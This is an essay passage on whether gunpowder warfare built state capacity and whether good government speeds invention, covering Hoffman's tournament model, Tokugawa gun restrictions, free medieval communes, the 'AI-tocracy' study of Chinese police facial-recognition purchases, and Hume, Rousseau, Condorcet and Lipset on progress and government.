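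Jeremy Black argues that causation ran the other way. Elites first had to agree that military change was necessary, and their consensus made it possible. Gennaioli and Voth concede part of this, since in their model cohesion determines which states respond. They also try to separate cause from effect by looking at wars among a country's neighbors, which its ruler did not choose, and find that war went with higher taxes. But in the test on tax pressure, which has only 45 observations, neighbors' wars weakly predict a country's own, so the study can't settle whether war made states strong or strong states went to war.

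The theory also has trouble explaining why war did not build states everywhere. Mangini and Petroff cite Miguel Centeno on South America and Jeffrey Herbst on Africa, who found that conflict was associated with weaker states there. They reply that in Europe gunpowder arrived quickly and reached rivals at about the same time. Scott Abramson has shown that small European states survived for centuries longer than the theory predicts. Mangini and Petroff answer that the richest cities could pay for their own walls.

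Japan is a harder case. According to Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, firearms were plentiful as Japan passed from constant civil war to a long peace, and all the changes Roberts described have parallels in its 16th-century wars. Yet the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who won those wars, left regional lords considerable autonomy in their domains. They relied more on supervision, hostages and ceremony than on a European-style centralized administration.

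Premise 4 mostly holds up against this history. Gunpowder made it more expensive for states to stay independent, and some governments raised the money by learning to tax and administer. The same weapons helped to destroy other states. The effect depended largely on whether a ruler could already get the nobles to pay, so gunpowder did not produce state capacity by itself.

### Hoffman's tournament

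Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at the California Institute of Technology, asked why gunpowder weapons improved so much faster in Europe than in the rest of the world. In a 2012 article he modeled war as a tournament between two rulers competing for a prize worth $P$, which could be territory, trade, glory, or victory over the enemies of the faith.

To compete at all, each ruler pays a fixed cost $b$ for an army, a navy or a tax system. He then chooses how many resources $z$ to put into the war. Each unit costs him $c$, which is a political cost. It is low if his subjects pay without much trouble and high if taxes provoke nobles to rebel. His chance of winning equals his share of the total resources, so ruler 1 can expect

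$$P\,\frac{z_1}{z_1+z_2} - c_1z_1 - b.$$

If each ruler makes the best choice given what the other does, their total military spending is

$$z_1+z_2=\frac{P}{c_1+c_2},$$

and ruler 1 wins with probability $c_2/(c_1+c_2)$, so the ruler with the lower political cost is the favorite. Let that be ruler 1, so that $c_1 \le c_2$. Ruler 2 can expect to gain $P\left(\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}\right)^2 - b$, and he fights only if this is not negative. Both rulers therefore go to war if

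$$P \ge b\left(1+\frac{c_2}{c_1}\right)^2.$$

If two rulers compete for a prize of 100, and each has a fixed cost of 10 and a political cost of 1, they fight, because the prize exceeds the minimum of $10 \times (1+1)^2 = 40$ needed for war. Together they spend 50 on top of the fixed costs, and each can expect a net gain of 15.

If the second ruler's political cost rises to 3, the prize would have to be worth $10 \times (1+3)^2 = 160$ for him to fight, so he stays out. If he fought, he would win only a quarter of the time and lose 3.75 on average. The other ruler takes the prize unopposed and has no reason to spend anything on better weapons.

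In the model, weapons improve through learning by doing. Commanders and gunsmiths find out in war what works and copy whoever won, so weapons improve more when rulers put more resources into fighting. There is plenty to learn from in the first example but nothing in the second. Eloranta's (2016) review of Hoffman's 2015 book lists four conditions for rapid improvement: frequent war, high military spending, a commitment to gunpowder technology, and few obstacles to adopting new methods. Europe, with many similar-sized states close together, met all four for centuries. China taxed lightly, had no equal rival and worried mainly about nomads, so its rulers invested in guns less consistently.

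The model assumes that even glory-hungry kings weigh gains against losses, but it doesn't require them to value sensible things. If a king values glory above the welfare of his people, $P$ is larger and he fights more often.

### What the tournament means for premise 3

Gunpowder weapons improved because rulers fought constantly for prizes they enjoyed themselves, while their subjects supplied most of the money and suffered most of the deaths. Gennaioli and Voth similarly describe early modern war as often "a private good for princes". This history fits poorly with Premise 3, which says that good government helps to produce technical progress. In Hoffman's model, a king could have a political cost of 1 because his people trust him or because they are too frightened to refuse him, and weapons improve just as fast in either case.

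In the model, good government could slow this kind of progress. Suppose a parliament forces a king to feel more of the suffering that his wars cause, so that his political cost rises from 1 to 3. If his rival faces no such parliament, the king drops out and the rival wins the prize. If both kings face one, they still go to war, since equal costs bring the threshold back to 40, but their total spending drops from 50 to about 17, which slows the arms race.

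Eloranta's main objection, which is more favorable to premise 3, is that Hoffman pays too little attention to how rulers financed their wars. The Dutch, and later the British, borrowed from their own merchants at low interest, which gave them a huge advantage by the end of the 18th century. Merchants accept low interest from governments they expect to repay them, so limits on a ruler's power could make him stronger in war. Good institutions may also help invention in general, and the evidence for that is much broader than the evidence from guns. Eloranta is also wary of Hoffman's suggestion that military progress helped bring about the Industrial Revolution, because military spending takes money and skill away from other uses.

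The premise needs rewording for gunpowder. State capacity, above all the ability to tax, sped up the improvement of weapons. Restraint helped where it made people more willing to lend and pay taxes, but the rulers who drove these improvements did not need to govern for the common good.

### Did gunpowder states learn restraint?

#### Bargains at home

Some rulers accepted limits on their power because they needed revenue. Gennaioli and Voth work out when local power holders would agree to a central tax system. Suppose a noble collects 20 a year from his district, and a central government could collect 50 there by removing the many local taxes on trade. If the constitution guarantees him at least 40 percent of that revenue, he receives 20 or more and has no reason to resist. A ruler who binds himself this way may be richer than one who does not. Gennaioli and Voth cite research by Mark Dincecco,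 which found that constrained governments in Europe between 1650 and 1913 taxed more than absolutist or fragmented ones.

Military technology can promote political virtue in this way, but only to a limited extent. The ruler takes on obligations only to people who can obstruct him, not to peasants or foreigners. Other rulers raised the money without bargaining. After Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740, it more than doubled annual tax revenue there, partly by suppressing the assemblies that had represented the region.

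#### The crossbow ban of 1139

Europeans tried to restrict the use of weapons before they had guns. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, forbade Christians to use "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" against other Christians, on pain of a solemn curse. Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council* gives the council's decisions with a Catholic historian's notes. The ban covered ordinary bows as well as crossbows and did not protect non-Christians, though people often describe it as a ban on a terrifying new weapon.

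The church's ban on crossbows had little visible effect on war. Richard I of England, who made heavy use of crossbowmen, died of a crossbow wound in 1199. In terms of the four abilities, the church could decide quickly and had a moral case, but it could enforce the ban only with a spiritual penalty, and it was asking princes to give up a weapon that their enemies would keep. Under Hoffman's tournament model, such a request should fail.

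#### Japan and the gun

Japan is the most famous example of a country that gave up a weapon it already had. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the story in a 1979 book. Portuguese sailors brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths copied them so fast that by 1575 one army could field 10,000 gunners. From 1603, in Perrin's account, the samurai turned against a weapon that let a hastily trained peasant kill an expert swordsman. The government monopolized gunmaking and allowed only tiny numbers of guns. Guns fell out of use until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and forced the country to rearm.

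In a passage quoted in an essay on the Nippon Foundation's website, Perrin offered Japan's experiment as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. He also thought it disproved the idea that people inevitably use any technology they develop. In *A Giant Step Back*, a review of the book, Watt (1979) doubted that an episode in a closed, feudal country during a long peace could support such broad conclusions.

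Japanese historians have since rejected Perrin's factual claims as well. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their findings. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors owned 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Galindo García estimates that perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation throughout the period. Villagers used them to hunt and to scare deer and boar away from crops, while the samurai turned marksmanship into a martial art and displayed their guns in processions. The "sword hunt" of 1588, in which the government ordered villagers to hand in their weapons, mainly concerned who could carry swords in public.

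Perrin was right that production collapsed. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 and about 500 a year or fewer around 1700. But much of what he called giving up the gun was a set of rules about what people could do with one:

- An order of 1610 forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that disobeyed.
- Villages kept track of licensed guns, checked who was fit to hold one and sealed those no longer in use.
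- Lords and villagers tacitly agreed not to shoot each other. Protesters fired guns as signals, and lords held back partly because they feared losing their legitimacy.

The major exception was a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, when both sides fired to kill. Afterwards one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his area. His successor gave them back in 1639.

This corrected history is more interesting than Perrin's for an argument about political capacity. The government could not have removed every gun, but it kept people from using them on each other for most of two centuries. It did so with all four abilities, including some restraint by the lords. Enomoto adds that villagers had less need of weapons once the domains protected them from bandits and from their neighbors. However, the restraint rested partly on the threat of collective massacre, and the rules helped keep the warrior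 class dominant.

The Tokugawa also had an advantage that few governments share, because they defeated their last serious rivals in 1615 and cut most foreign contact in the 1630s. In Hoffman's terms, only one contestant was left in the tournament, so weapons stopped improving without anyone having to renounce them. Japanese officials had known since 1643 of the flintlock, a more reliable gun than the matchlock, but it remained a curiosity. When foreign warships came, the shogunate was too weak to rearm the country itself and had to let the regional lords do it, and some of those lords then helped overthrow the shogunate.

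#### Fewer years at war

European governments gradually took control of private violence too, as cities lost their independent armies and nobles their fortresses. Their own violence is harder to assess. Figures by the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, which Gennaioli and Voth reproduce, give the share of years in which a war between great powers was under way:

| Century | Share of years with a great-power war |
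|---|---|
| 16th | 95% |
| 17th | 94% |
| 18th | 78% |
| 19th | 40% |
| 20th | 53% |

The drop after 1700 is the best evidence that stronger states became more restrained, but it is weak. The measure counts years rather than deaths, so the 20th century looks far more peaceful than the 17th despite its two world wars. It also captures little of what Europeans did elsewhere. By Gennaioli and Voth's count, the main peace settlements of 1500 to 1780 transferred territory equal to 14 percent of the earth's land surface between rulers, much of it overseas.

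Weapons kept improving in the 19th century even though wars became less frequent. In Hoffman's account, governments continued to compete during the long spells of peace between 1815 and 1914, but by then research and development could improve weapons without a war to test them. Progress no longer depended on learning from fighting, as it had earlier in his tournament. Earlier commanders had learned what new weapons did by using them against each other almost every year, and the loss of that experience may help to explain why the commanders of 1914 understood their machine guns and artillery so poorly.

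## Does good government produce technical progress?

Gunpowder weapons improved fastest under rulers who fought for their own gain. That counts against premise 3, that good government helps to produce technical progress. The premise has much better support for inventions other than weapons, which are the majority, though how much better depends on what "good" means.

### Hume on free government

In his 1742 essay *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that the arts and sciences can first arise only under a free government. By this he means a government that has to obey general laws, whether or not many people can vote for it.

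Hume's argument starts with a ruler in an early society, whom he calls a "barbarous monarch". The monarch can't supervise a large country in person, so he gives local governors complete power over everyone below them. Since he can punish a governor whenever he likes, he feels no need for laws, and his subjects live at the governors' mercy. Even a crude republic has to develop laws to survive, because an official whom no law restrains will soon take it over. Hume then traces knowledge back to law: "From law arises security: From security curiosity: And from curiosity knowledge." Elsewhere he tells a gentler story, in which rulers enforce property rules that people have already worked out for their common benefit. *Laws Not Men* contrasts the two accounts.

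Hume was careful to say "at first". He thought that once free peoples had created the sciences, an orderly monarchy could import them and do well with them. In his essay *Of Civil Liberty*, he repeats the ancient observation that the arts and sciences arose among free nations and not among the wealthy Persians and Egyptians. But he admits that France was a large exception, because its learning matched any nation's even though it had hardly ever been free.

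Nobody can test a claim about origins on a modern country, because every modern country imported most of its science. We can test the looser claim that good government speeds up invention, but "good government" may mean any of these:

- Capable government has high state capacity.
- Limited government can't seize property or silence critics at will, because laws or rival powers hold it back. This is one form of political virtue, and it is close to what Hume meant by freedom.
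- Democratic government lets citizens choose and dismiss their rulers.

Limits and elections don't always come together. Many medieval towns limited their rulers while a few rich families held all the offices.

### Secure property and its limits as an explanation

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, have made the best-known modern case that limited government encourages technical progress. An inventor pays the costs now and earns the returns later, if at all. If a ruler can take those returns, or let a favorite do so, the inventor has little reason to start. Inventions can also ruin existing businesses, whose owners will ask the government to ban or tax the new competitor. A government that has to treat everyone by the same rules finds it harder to grant such requests.

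Rulers may also fear that inventions will weaken their hold on power. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the monarchs of Russia and Austria held back railways and factories in the early 19th century because they feared revolution. In their model, rulers who face strong political competition don't block new technology, since they would lose power if they fell behind. Rulers who feel completely secure don't block it either, because it can't threaten their position, so even an autocrat may welcome inventions. Rulers between these two extremes do block new technology, unless a foreign threat forces them to modernize.

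The main evidence is about income. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson compared 64 former European colonies. Europeans tended to set up governments that extracted wealth where disease killed settlers, while settlers who survived built institutions that protected their own property. The economists used settler deaths to isolate the effect of institutions, and estimated that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could raise its income as much as sevenfold in the long run. David Albouy, another economist, later objected that the mortality figures for more than half of the countries were borrowed from other countries. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that secure property makes a country inventive, because a country can grow rich by adopting other people's inventions.

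Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize, argues that secure property and honest courts help to explain why people trade and invest more, but not how they learned enough about nature to build steam engines. The Dutch Republic had secure property and cheap credit long before Britain industrialized, but it did not industrialize first.

Hume saw the same difficulty. In a passage quoted in *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that greed motivates everyone, everywhere, while curiosity needs youth, leisure, education, genius and example. Good laws can reward greed fairly reliably, but it is harder for them to foster curiosity.

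Mokyr's own explanation, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), is that between about 1500 and 1700, European thinkers came to believe that knowledge of nature could improve ordinary life. They wrote to each other across borders, published their results and attacked each other's mistakes. Governments mattered mostly because no single one could stop this. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's books, he had his last great work on physics printed in Leiden, in the Dutch Republic. Hume also thought learning did best among small neighboring states, because division holds back the power of rulers. In Hoffman's tournament, rivalry between states plays a similar role in improving guns. On this view, inventors benefit from limits on what any ruler can suppress, and Europe's rulers created much of that limit by accident.

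### Free cities from the 11th to the 19th century

Serafinelli and Tabellini (2022), in *Creativity over time and space*, looked for an effect of free government on creativity in European cities. They collected records of 21,906 people who became famous in the arts, the humanities, science or business, and counted how many were born in each city in each century, per 1,000 inhabitants. They used birthplaces because surroundings matter most to the young. They then examined what happened when a city became a commune, meaning that it gained its own council, which could restrain the church, the state or the local lord. Communes also typically protected trade and personal freedoms.

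When a city became a commune, births of famous people there rose by about a quarter relative to the average. They had not been rising beforehand, and they rose again in the following century. A growing merchant class might have caused both the self-government and the famous births, by demanding the first and by paying for art and schools. The two economists therefore predicted which cities would become communes from the share of other cities in the same region that were communes, while allowing for how creative the neighboring cities were. Self-government often spread in regional waves after a war of succession or the death of a lord, events that had little to do with any one city's merchants. The effect estimated this way was larger, nearly half of the average, or about 1.4 more famous births per city each century.

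Wealth predicted much less than one would expect. Famous births did not rise after changes in city size or, in 18 cities with good records, after changes in skilled workers' wages. Elizabethan London and Renaissance Florence produced much of their best work in hard times, while rich Genoa produced little for centuries.

Free cities also attracted talent. Famous people from the same birthplace moved to them at a rate about 70 percent higher than to other cities, some to escape censorship or persecution. Migration to cities that became state capitals rose even more, by about 130 percent. Creative people seem to have gone both where rulers left them alone and where rulers had money to spend.

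The study has some weaknesses as evidence for premise 3:

- More than half of the famous people worked in the arts. However, British cities with more famous births also produced more of the lesser-known mechanics and engineers of the Industrial Revolution. A rise of 10 points in famous births went with a rise of 1.8 points in such inventors and 1.6 points in their patents.
- The result depends on the middle of the period. If one leaves out the 11th to 14th centuries, or the 18th and 19th, the effect is still positive but no longer statistically significant.
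- A single yes-or-no variable covers local autonomy, secure property and personal freedom together, so the data can't show which of them mattered.

The communes were not democracies either. Serafinelli and Tabellini, following an older historian, call them "constitutional oligarchies" that represented merchants, bankers and landowners. The study therefore provides good evidence for limited government but very little evidence about elections.

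It also allows a rough check on another of Hume's claims, that once the arts and sciences reach perfection in a nation, they necessarily decline there. Of the cities in the top quarter for famous births in one century, 43 percent were still in it the next, while 79 percent of the largest cities kept their rank for size. Creative cities lost their lead more often than large ones, but many kept it, so "necessarily" is too strong.

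### Democracy, free inquiry and patents

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1940s that open societies solve problems better because people can criticize what their leaders do. Economists have tested a version of this argument, known as the Popper hypothesis, by asking whether democracy increases patenting.

Democracies patent more than autocracies, but that might be because they are richer. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) used data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010 to compare how patenting changed in countries that became democratic with how it changed over the same years in countries that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. It found no direct positive effect of democracy on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

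Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, studied 132 countries from 1980 to 2017 and reached a different result. They found that democracy promotes innovation, and that the size of the effect depends on a country's level of development, trade and openness to the world. They used past values of the data to deal with the possibility that innovation also affects politics.

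These studies differ in the years and countries they cover, their methods, and what they count. Wang and colleagues include trademark applications, which measure new brands more than new inventions. Patent counts are also imperfect, because a government can inflate them by subsidizing applications, as China's did. The comparison by Gao and colleagues comes closer to the question in premise 3, because it follows countries as their government changes. It could still miss benefits that take generations to appear, as some did in the European cities. Nobody can yet say with confidence that introducing elections makes a country more inventive.

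Studies of free inquiry give clearer results. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) covers 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. A large improvement in academic freedom, of one standard deviation, was associated with 41 percent more patent applications and 29 percent more citations to them. The true effect could be much smaller, because academic freedom scores rest on expert judgment and a country that is becoming scientifically successful may also become more tolerant of its professors.

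The Catholic Church began publishing lists of forbidden books in the 16th century, providing a natural test of the effects of press censorship. In *Freedom of the Press?* (2021), Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert found that this censorship reduced the printing of the listed authors, as the church intended, but also slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities.

A country can have free inquiry without being a democracy. Imperial Germany led the world in chemistry under a government that answered to the emperor, while its professors were largely free to choose what they researched and taught. This may help explain why studies of elections disagree, since elections and free inquiry often occur together but either can exist without the other.

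### Soviet rockets and Chinese AI

The Soviet Union, whose government was neither limited nor democratic, launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. In 1938 its secret police had arrested Sergei Korolev, who later led the rocket program, and sent him to a labor camp. Such a state can still gather engineers, money and factories around one goal, especially when it faces an enemy.

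The Soviet government had more trouble finding out when it was wrong. In 1948 it backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and this set Soviet biology back many years. In the late 1960s it chose to copy IBM's computers instead of developing its own designs. Soviet leaders chose rocketry and supported it for decades, so it shows what a capable state can do with a priority but not how well such a state does across all the sciences.

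China is a harder case because its success is broader. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models are American, but the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are only some months behind. According to The Record (November 2026), the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American companies were adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap and work well. The generalization that free governments innovate better would not, by itself, have led anyone to predict this.

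Hume's distinction between creating a science and importing it explains some of China's progress in AI. Chinese companies built on methods that researchers elsewhere had published, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers described in 2017. China's AI companies also compete hard with each other, so the party's political monopoly doesn't extend to every market. Still, working this close to the frontier takes more than copying, and one study argues that repression has contributed to the progress.

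### AI-tocracy

Economists have usually assumed that autocracy hinders invention, because new technology threatens the autocrat's income and power, and entrepreneurs invest less when the state can take what they build. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) propose an exception for technologies that help a ruler stay in power. They tested it in three steps, using facial recognition in China.

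#### Unrest leads to purchases

The team took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They matched the reports with government contracts and with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a large administrative district) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

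Fast-growing places might have had both more protests and larger technology budgets. The researchers therefore used weather, since conditions such as thunderstorms affect whether people protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. Purchases rose even more after unrest that depended on the weather, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Places that had bought AI later hired fewer police officers, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks.

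#### Purchases reduce later unrest

The researchers couldn't simply check whether prefectures with more AI had fewer protests, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. They looked instead at how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. Let $A$ be a prefecture's existing stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. In their main estimate, each standard deviation of protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about

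$$0.92 - 0.23A$$

standard deviations. The effect of the weather is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock, 0.69 with a stock one standard deviation higher, and 0.46 with two. So one standard deviation of extra AI removed about a quarter of the effect. Where police had bought plenty of cameras as well, the reduction was about half. Cameras without the AI had no clear effect, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and public banks had bought.

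This is the least secure of the three steps. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI was not random, and prefectures that bought more of it may have become stricter in other ways, although the result held when the researchers allowed for police hiring. The estimate of 0.23 is also imprecise, and in some versions it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The data include only unrest that reached the news, but the team argues that censors mostly left local unrest alone, and the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

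#### The contracts help the companies

The last step concerns the companies' new software, which they have to register with a ministry. The researchers looked at companies whose first contract came from police in a prefecture with recent unrest. Before the contract, these companies' software output followed the same trend as that of other companies. In the two years after it, such a company produced about 10 more pieces of software than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of these were for commercial customers, although the program that sorted software by customer was right only 72 percent of the time.

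Because winning any government contract might help a company, the researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from other government offices in places with similar levels of unrest. Police contracts still led to about 10 more software products in the simplest comparison. The difference fell to about four once the researchers controlled for the size of the company and of the contract, and it was no longer statistically significant in the version without the weather data. They argue that controlling for size removes part of the effect they want to measure, because large police contracts are one of the ways politics helps these companies.

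Companies with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, though exports were rare. Other facial-recognition companies nearby did not seem to lose out.

#### How much the cycle explains

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. Unrest leads police to buy AI, AI makes unrest less likely, and the purchases pay for better AI. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. The software they counted consists mostly of new products rather than major inventions, and they could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew talent away from other fields. They also acknowledge that fear of expropriation could outweigh the effect.

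The most important question for premise 3 is what the police contracts provided. Part of what they provided was money and steady demand, which democracies also supply, as the paper points out. The US defense research agency DARPA paid for early work on the internet, and the French state built up nuclear engineering. This part of the cycle needs a capable state, but the state doesn't have to be repressive.

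The other part was data. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Companies that work with such records can reuse what they learn in products for shops and offices. A government under strict limits would not collect the faces of 30 million people for its police, so its companies would lack that advantage. In this field, a government's lack of restraint probably does speed up technical progress.

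### Which kind of good government helps

For capable government, the evidence supports premise 3 in fields that the government has decided to support, and there is some evidence beyond them. Serafinelli and Tabellini cite research by Dittmar and Meisenzahl on German cities whose 16th-century laws set up public schooling and strengthened the local state. Those cities then produced more highly skilled people. For limited government, the evidence is good across many fields, and free inquiry seems to be the most important part. For democracy as such, the evidence is mixed, so elections are the weakest of the three grounds for the premise.

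This affects how far the gap between capability and political capacity can grow. The simple model at the start, in which decaying government slows invention until capability levels off, treated political capacity as a single number. If a government instead loses its restraint but keeps its ability to organize and pay for research, progress may slow in the fields that depend on free inquiry while weapons and surveillance keep improving, because the government wants them. The technologies most dangerous in the hands of an unrestrained government would then be the last to slow down.

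Some of the protection would remain, because weapons designers need new mathematics, physics and computing. A country that silences its scientists will eventually run short of these if it can't copy enough from abroad.

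## Does technical progress produce better government?

Premise 4, that technical progress does not by itself produce good government, contradicts a common hope. Some 18th-century philosophers expected the spread of knowledge to improve government, social scientists of the 1950s expected economic growth to do so, and many people in the 1990s expected the same of the internet.

### Rousseau on corruption

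In 1750 the Academy of Dijon, a French learned society, gave its essay prize to *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts* by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, then an obscure writer from Geneva. The Academy had asked whether the revival of learning in Europe had purified morals. Rousseau answered that it had corrupted them, and that virtue had always declined as learning advanced.

Rousseau's evidence is a list of states and empires. In his account, Egypt taught the world philosophy and then fell to a series of conquerors. The Greeks defeated Asia twice while their literature was young, but submitted to Macedon after perfecting the arts. China gave its highest offices to scholars, and the Tartars conquered it anyway. Sparta drove out artists and scholars and produced heroes. The list proves little, because Rousseau picked the cases himself and often treated losing a war as proof of bad morals. Sparta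 eventually lost its power too, and its citizens lived off the labor of an enslaved population.

Rousseau is more convincing on how learning corrupts. He argues that a society that honors talent stops rewarding honesty, until it has plenty of physicists and painters but "we no longer have citizens". The arts also serve rulers, because they "spread garlands of flowers over the iron chains" and people come to love their servitude. In a footnote he adds that princes like their subjects to acquire new tastes, since every new need is another chain. His example is Alexander the Great, who made a fishing people give up fishing and eat ordinary food so that they would depend on him. The argument about needs works even if learning leaves morals untouched, because whoever supplies something people can't do without has power over them.

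Rousseau's remedy is milder than the rest of his essay. He wants kings to bring the best scholars into their councils and warns that nations will stay wretched while power and wisdom remain apart. So he thinks knowledge can improve government if rulers deliberately let it, which is consistent with premise 4.

### Hume and Condorcet on progress

David Hume defended the opposite view two years later in *Of Refinement in the Arts*. He argued that an "indissoluble chain" links industry, knowledge and humanity, and he doubted that people who could not make a spinning wheel could design a good government. In his account, trades keep people busy, and an age that produces good weavers usually produces good philosophers. People move to cities, join clubs, and grow milder from the habit of talking to each other. Rulers learn that harshness drives subjects to revolt and then leaves the rebels no reason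 to give up.

Hume also explained more specifically how commerce changes politics. In a country that lives only by farming, he argued, society consists of landowners and their dependent tenants, and the landowners either submit to an absolute king or fight each other. Commerce spreads property to farmers, tradesmen and merchants. This "middling rank" is too independent to accept a tyrant and cannot hope to tyrannize others, so it wants equal laws that protect its property. Hume attributed the power of the House of Commons to this change.

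Hume blamed Rome's decline on its badly designed government and unlimited conquests, though Rome was the standard example of a state ruined by luxury. He recommended comparing nations of the same period, since people tend to idealize their ancestors. He wrote that Poland had the least developed arts and the most corruption in Europe, and that its nobles kept their crown elective only to sell it to the highest bidder.

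One of Hume's examples weakens the case that technical progress improves government. To show how the arts strengthen a state, he pointed out that Charles VIII of France exhausted his kingdom in the 1490s by sending about 20,000 men to Italy, while Louis XIV kept more than 400,000 in pay through almost thirty years of war. France had gained a great deal of state capacity, but its neighbors would probably not have called it more restrained. On liberty, Hume claimed only that progress in the arts has a natural tendency to "preserve, if not produce" free government, which is a stronger claim about countries that are already free than about the rest.

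The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, was less cautious. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution, and it appeared in 1795, the year after he died in prison. In a chapter reprinted as *The Print Revolution*, he argues that cheap books let scattered people consider the same argument almost at once, which creates a public opinion that no ruler controls and lets critics attack an error before it becomes established. He thought censorship would fail because a free press in "a single corner of the earth" could keep the truth available. Rousseau, by contrast, had predicted that kings would soon take pains to banish the "terrible art" of printing.

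The last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, extends the argument to morals. Condorcet thought that people do wrong mostly because they mistake their own interests, so better moral and political science should improve conduct much as physics improves machines. Good laws would align each person's interest with the common interest, and universal schooling would teach citizens to choose and monitor their officials. He concluded that nature had joined "truth, happiness, and virtue", and that tyrants would one day exist only in history books and on the stage.

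Condorcet's book contains a strong objection to the idea that technical progress produces better government. He admired the voyages of discovery as a triumph of knowledge, but wrote that they had covered the Americas with the bones of five million people. He said their benefits would never make up for those deaths until Europe treated other peoples as equals. Better navigation had not made Europeans behave better. His hopes also rest on schools, fair laws and equal rights, which people have to fight for, so even he did not expect machines alone to improve government.

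### How much feedback would close the gap

The disagreement between Rousseau and Hume fits easily into the earlier model of invention, $dC/dt = aP$, if political capacity $P$ now responds to technical capability $C$ as well:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = bC.$$

Premise 4 corresponds to $b = 0$, Hume's view to a positive $b$, and Rousseau's to a negative one.

If $b$ is positive, $C$ and $P$ both grow without limit, and their ratio approaches

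$$\frac{C}{P} = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}.$$

If $a$ is four times as large as $b$, capability ends up at twice the level of political capacity, and the gap keeps widening even though government improves every year. The gap closes only if $b$ is at least as large as $a$, that is, if inventions improve government at least as strongly as government speeds up invention. If $b$ is negative, political capacity falls to zero after a finite time and invention stops with it, which resembles Rousseau's story of Rome.

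So optimists need to show more than that technology does governments some good. Researchers can't measure $b$ without a common scale, but they can at least try to determine its sign.

### Lipset and the wealth of democracies

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave the hopeful view its modern form in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). He proposed that the richer a nation is, the better its chances of sustaining democracy. By democracy he meant a system that gives people regular constitutional opportunities to change their government. He divided the countries of two regions into more and less democratic groups and compared their averages:

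| Group | People per motor vehicle | Yearly income per head | Employed men working in agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and English-speaking countries, more democratic | 17 | $695 | 21% |
| Europe and English-speaking countries, less democratic | 143 | $308 | 41% |
| Latin America, less dictatorial | 99 | $171 | 52% |
| Latin America, more dictatorial | 274 | $119 | 67% |

His measure of wealth also included telephones, radios and newspapers, so it partly measured how far technology had spread. He argued that people who are not desperately poor can take part in politics without falling for demagogues, and that education teaches them to tolerate opponents. In surveys from several countries, education predicted support for democratic values better than income or occupation did.

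Germany was the obvious exception, since it was industrial, urban and well educated when it became a dictatorship. Lipset replied that a single exception can't refute a statistical tendency, and that historical events had kept many citizens from seeing German democracy as legitimate. His statistical point is fair, but a tendency is less reassuring when the technology is dangerous, because one exception can do enormous harm.

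### Testing the link between income and democracy

Rich countries might be democratic because of something in their past that made them both rich and democratic. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tested for this with an equation that, leaving out some extra controls, is

$$d_{it} = \alpha d_{i,t-1} + \gamma y_{i,t-1} + \mu_t + \delta_i + u_{it}.$$

Here $d_{it}$ is the democracy score of country $i$ at time $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y$ is the logarithm of income per head. The term $\mu_t$ captures worldwide trends and $u_{it}$ is the error. The term $\delta_i$ is a separate constant for each country, known as a fixed effect, which absorbs whatever stays the same about the country throughout the period, such as its colonial history. With this term included, $\gamma$ measures whether a country such as Colombia becomes more democratic as it gets richer.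 Otherwise $\gamma$ would partly reflect the fact that the United States is both richer and more democratic than Colombia.

Their simplest comparisons already show the difference. Converted to the effect of doubling a country's income, the results are:

| Comparison | Change in democracy score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Between 147 countries in the 1990s | +0.13 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Within 102 countries, 1970 to 1995 | +0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
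| Within 37 countries, 1900 to 2000 | +0.02 | −0.04 to 0.09 |

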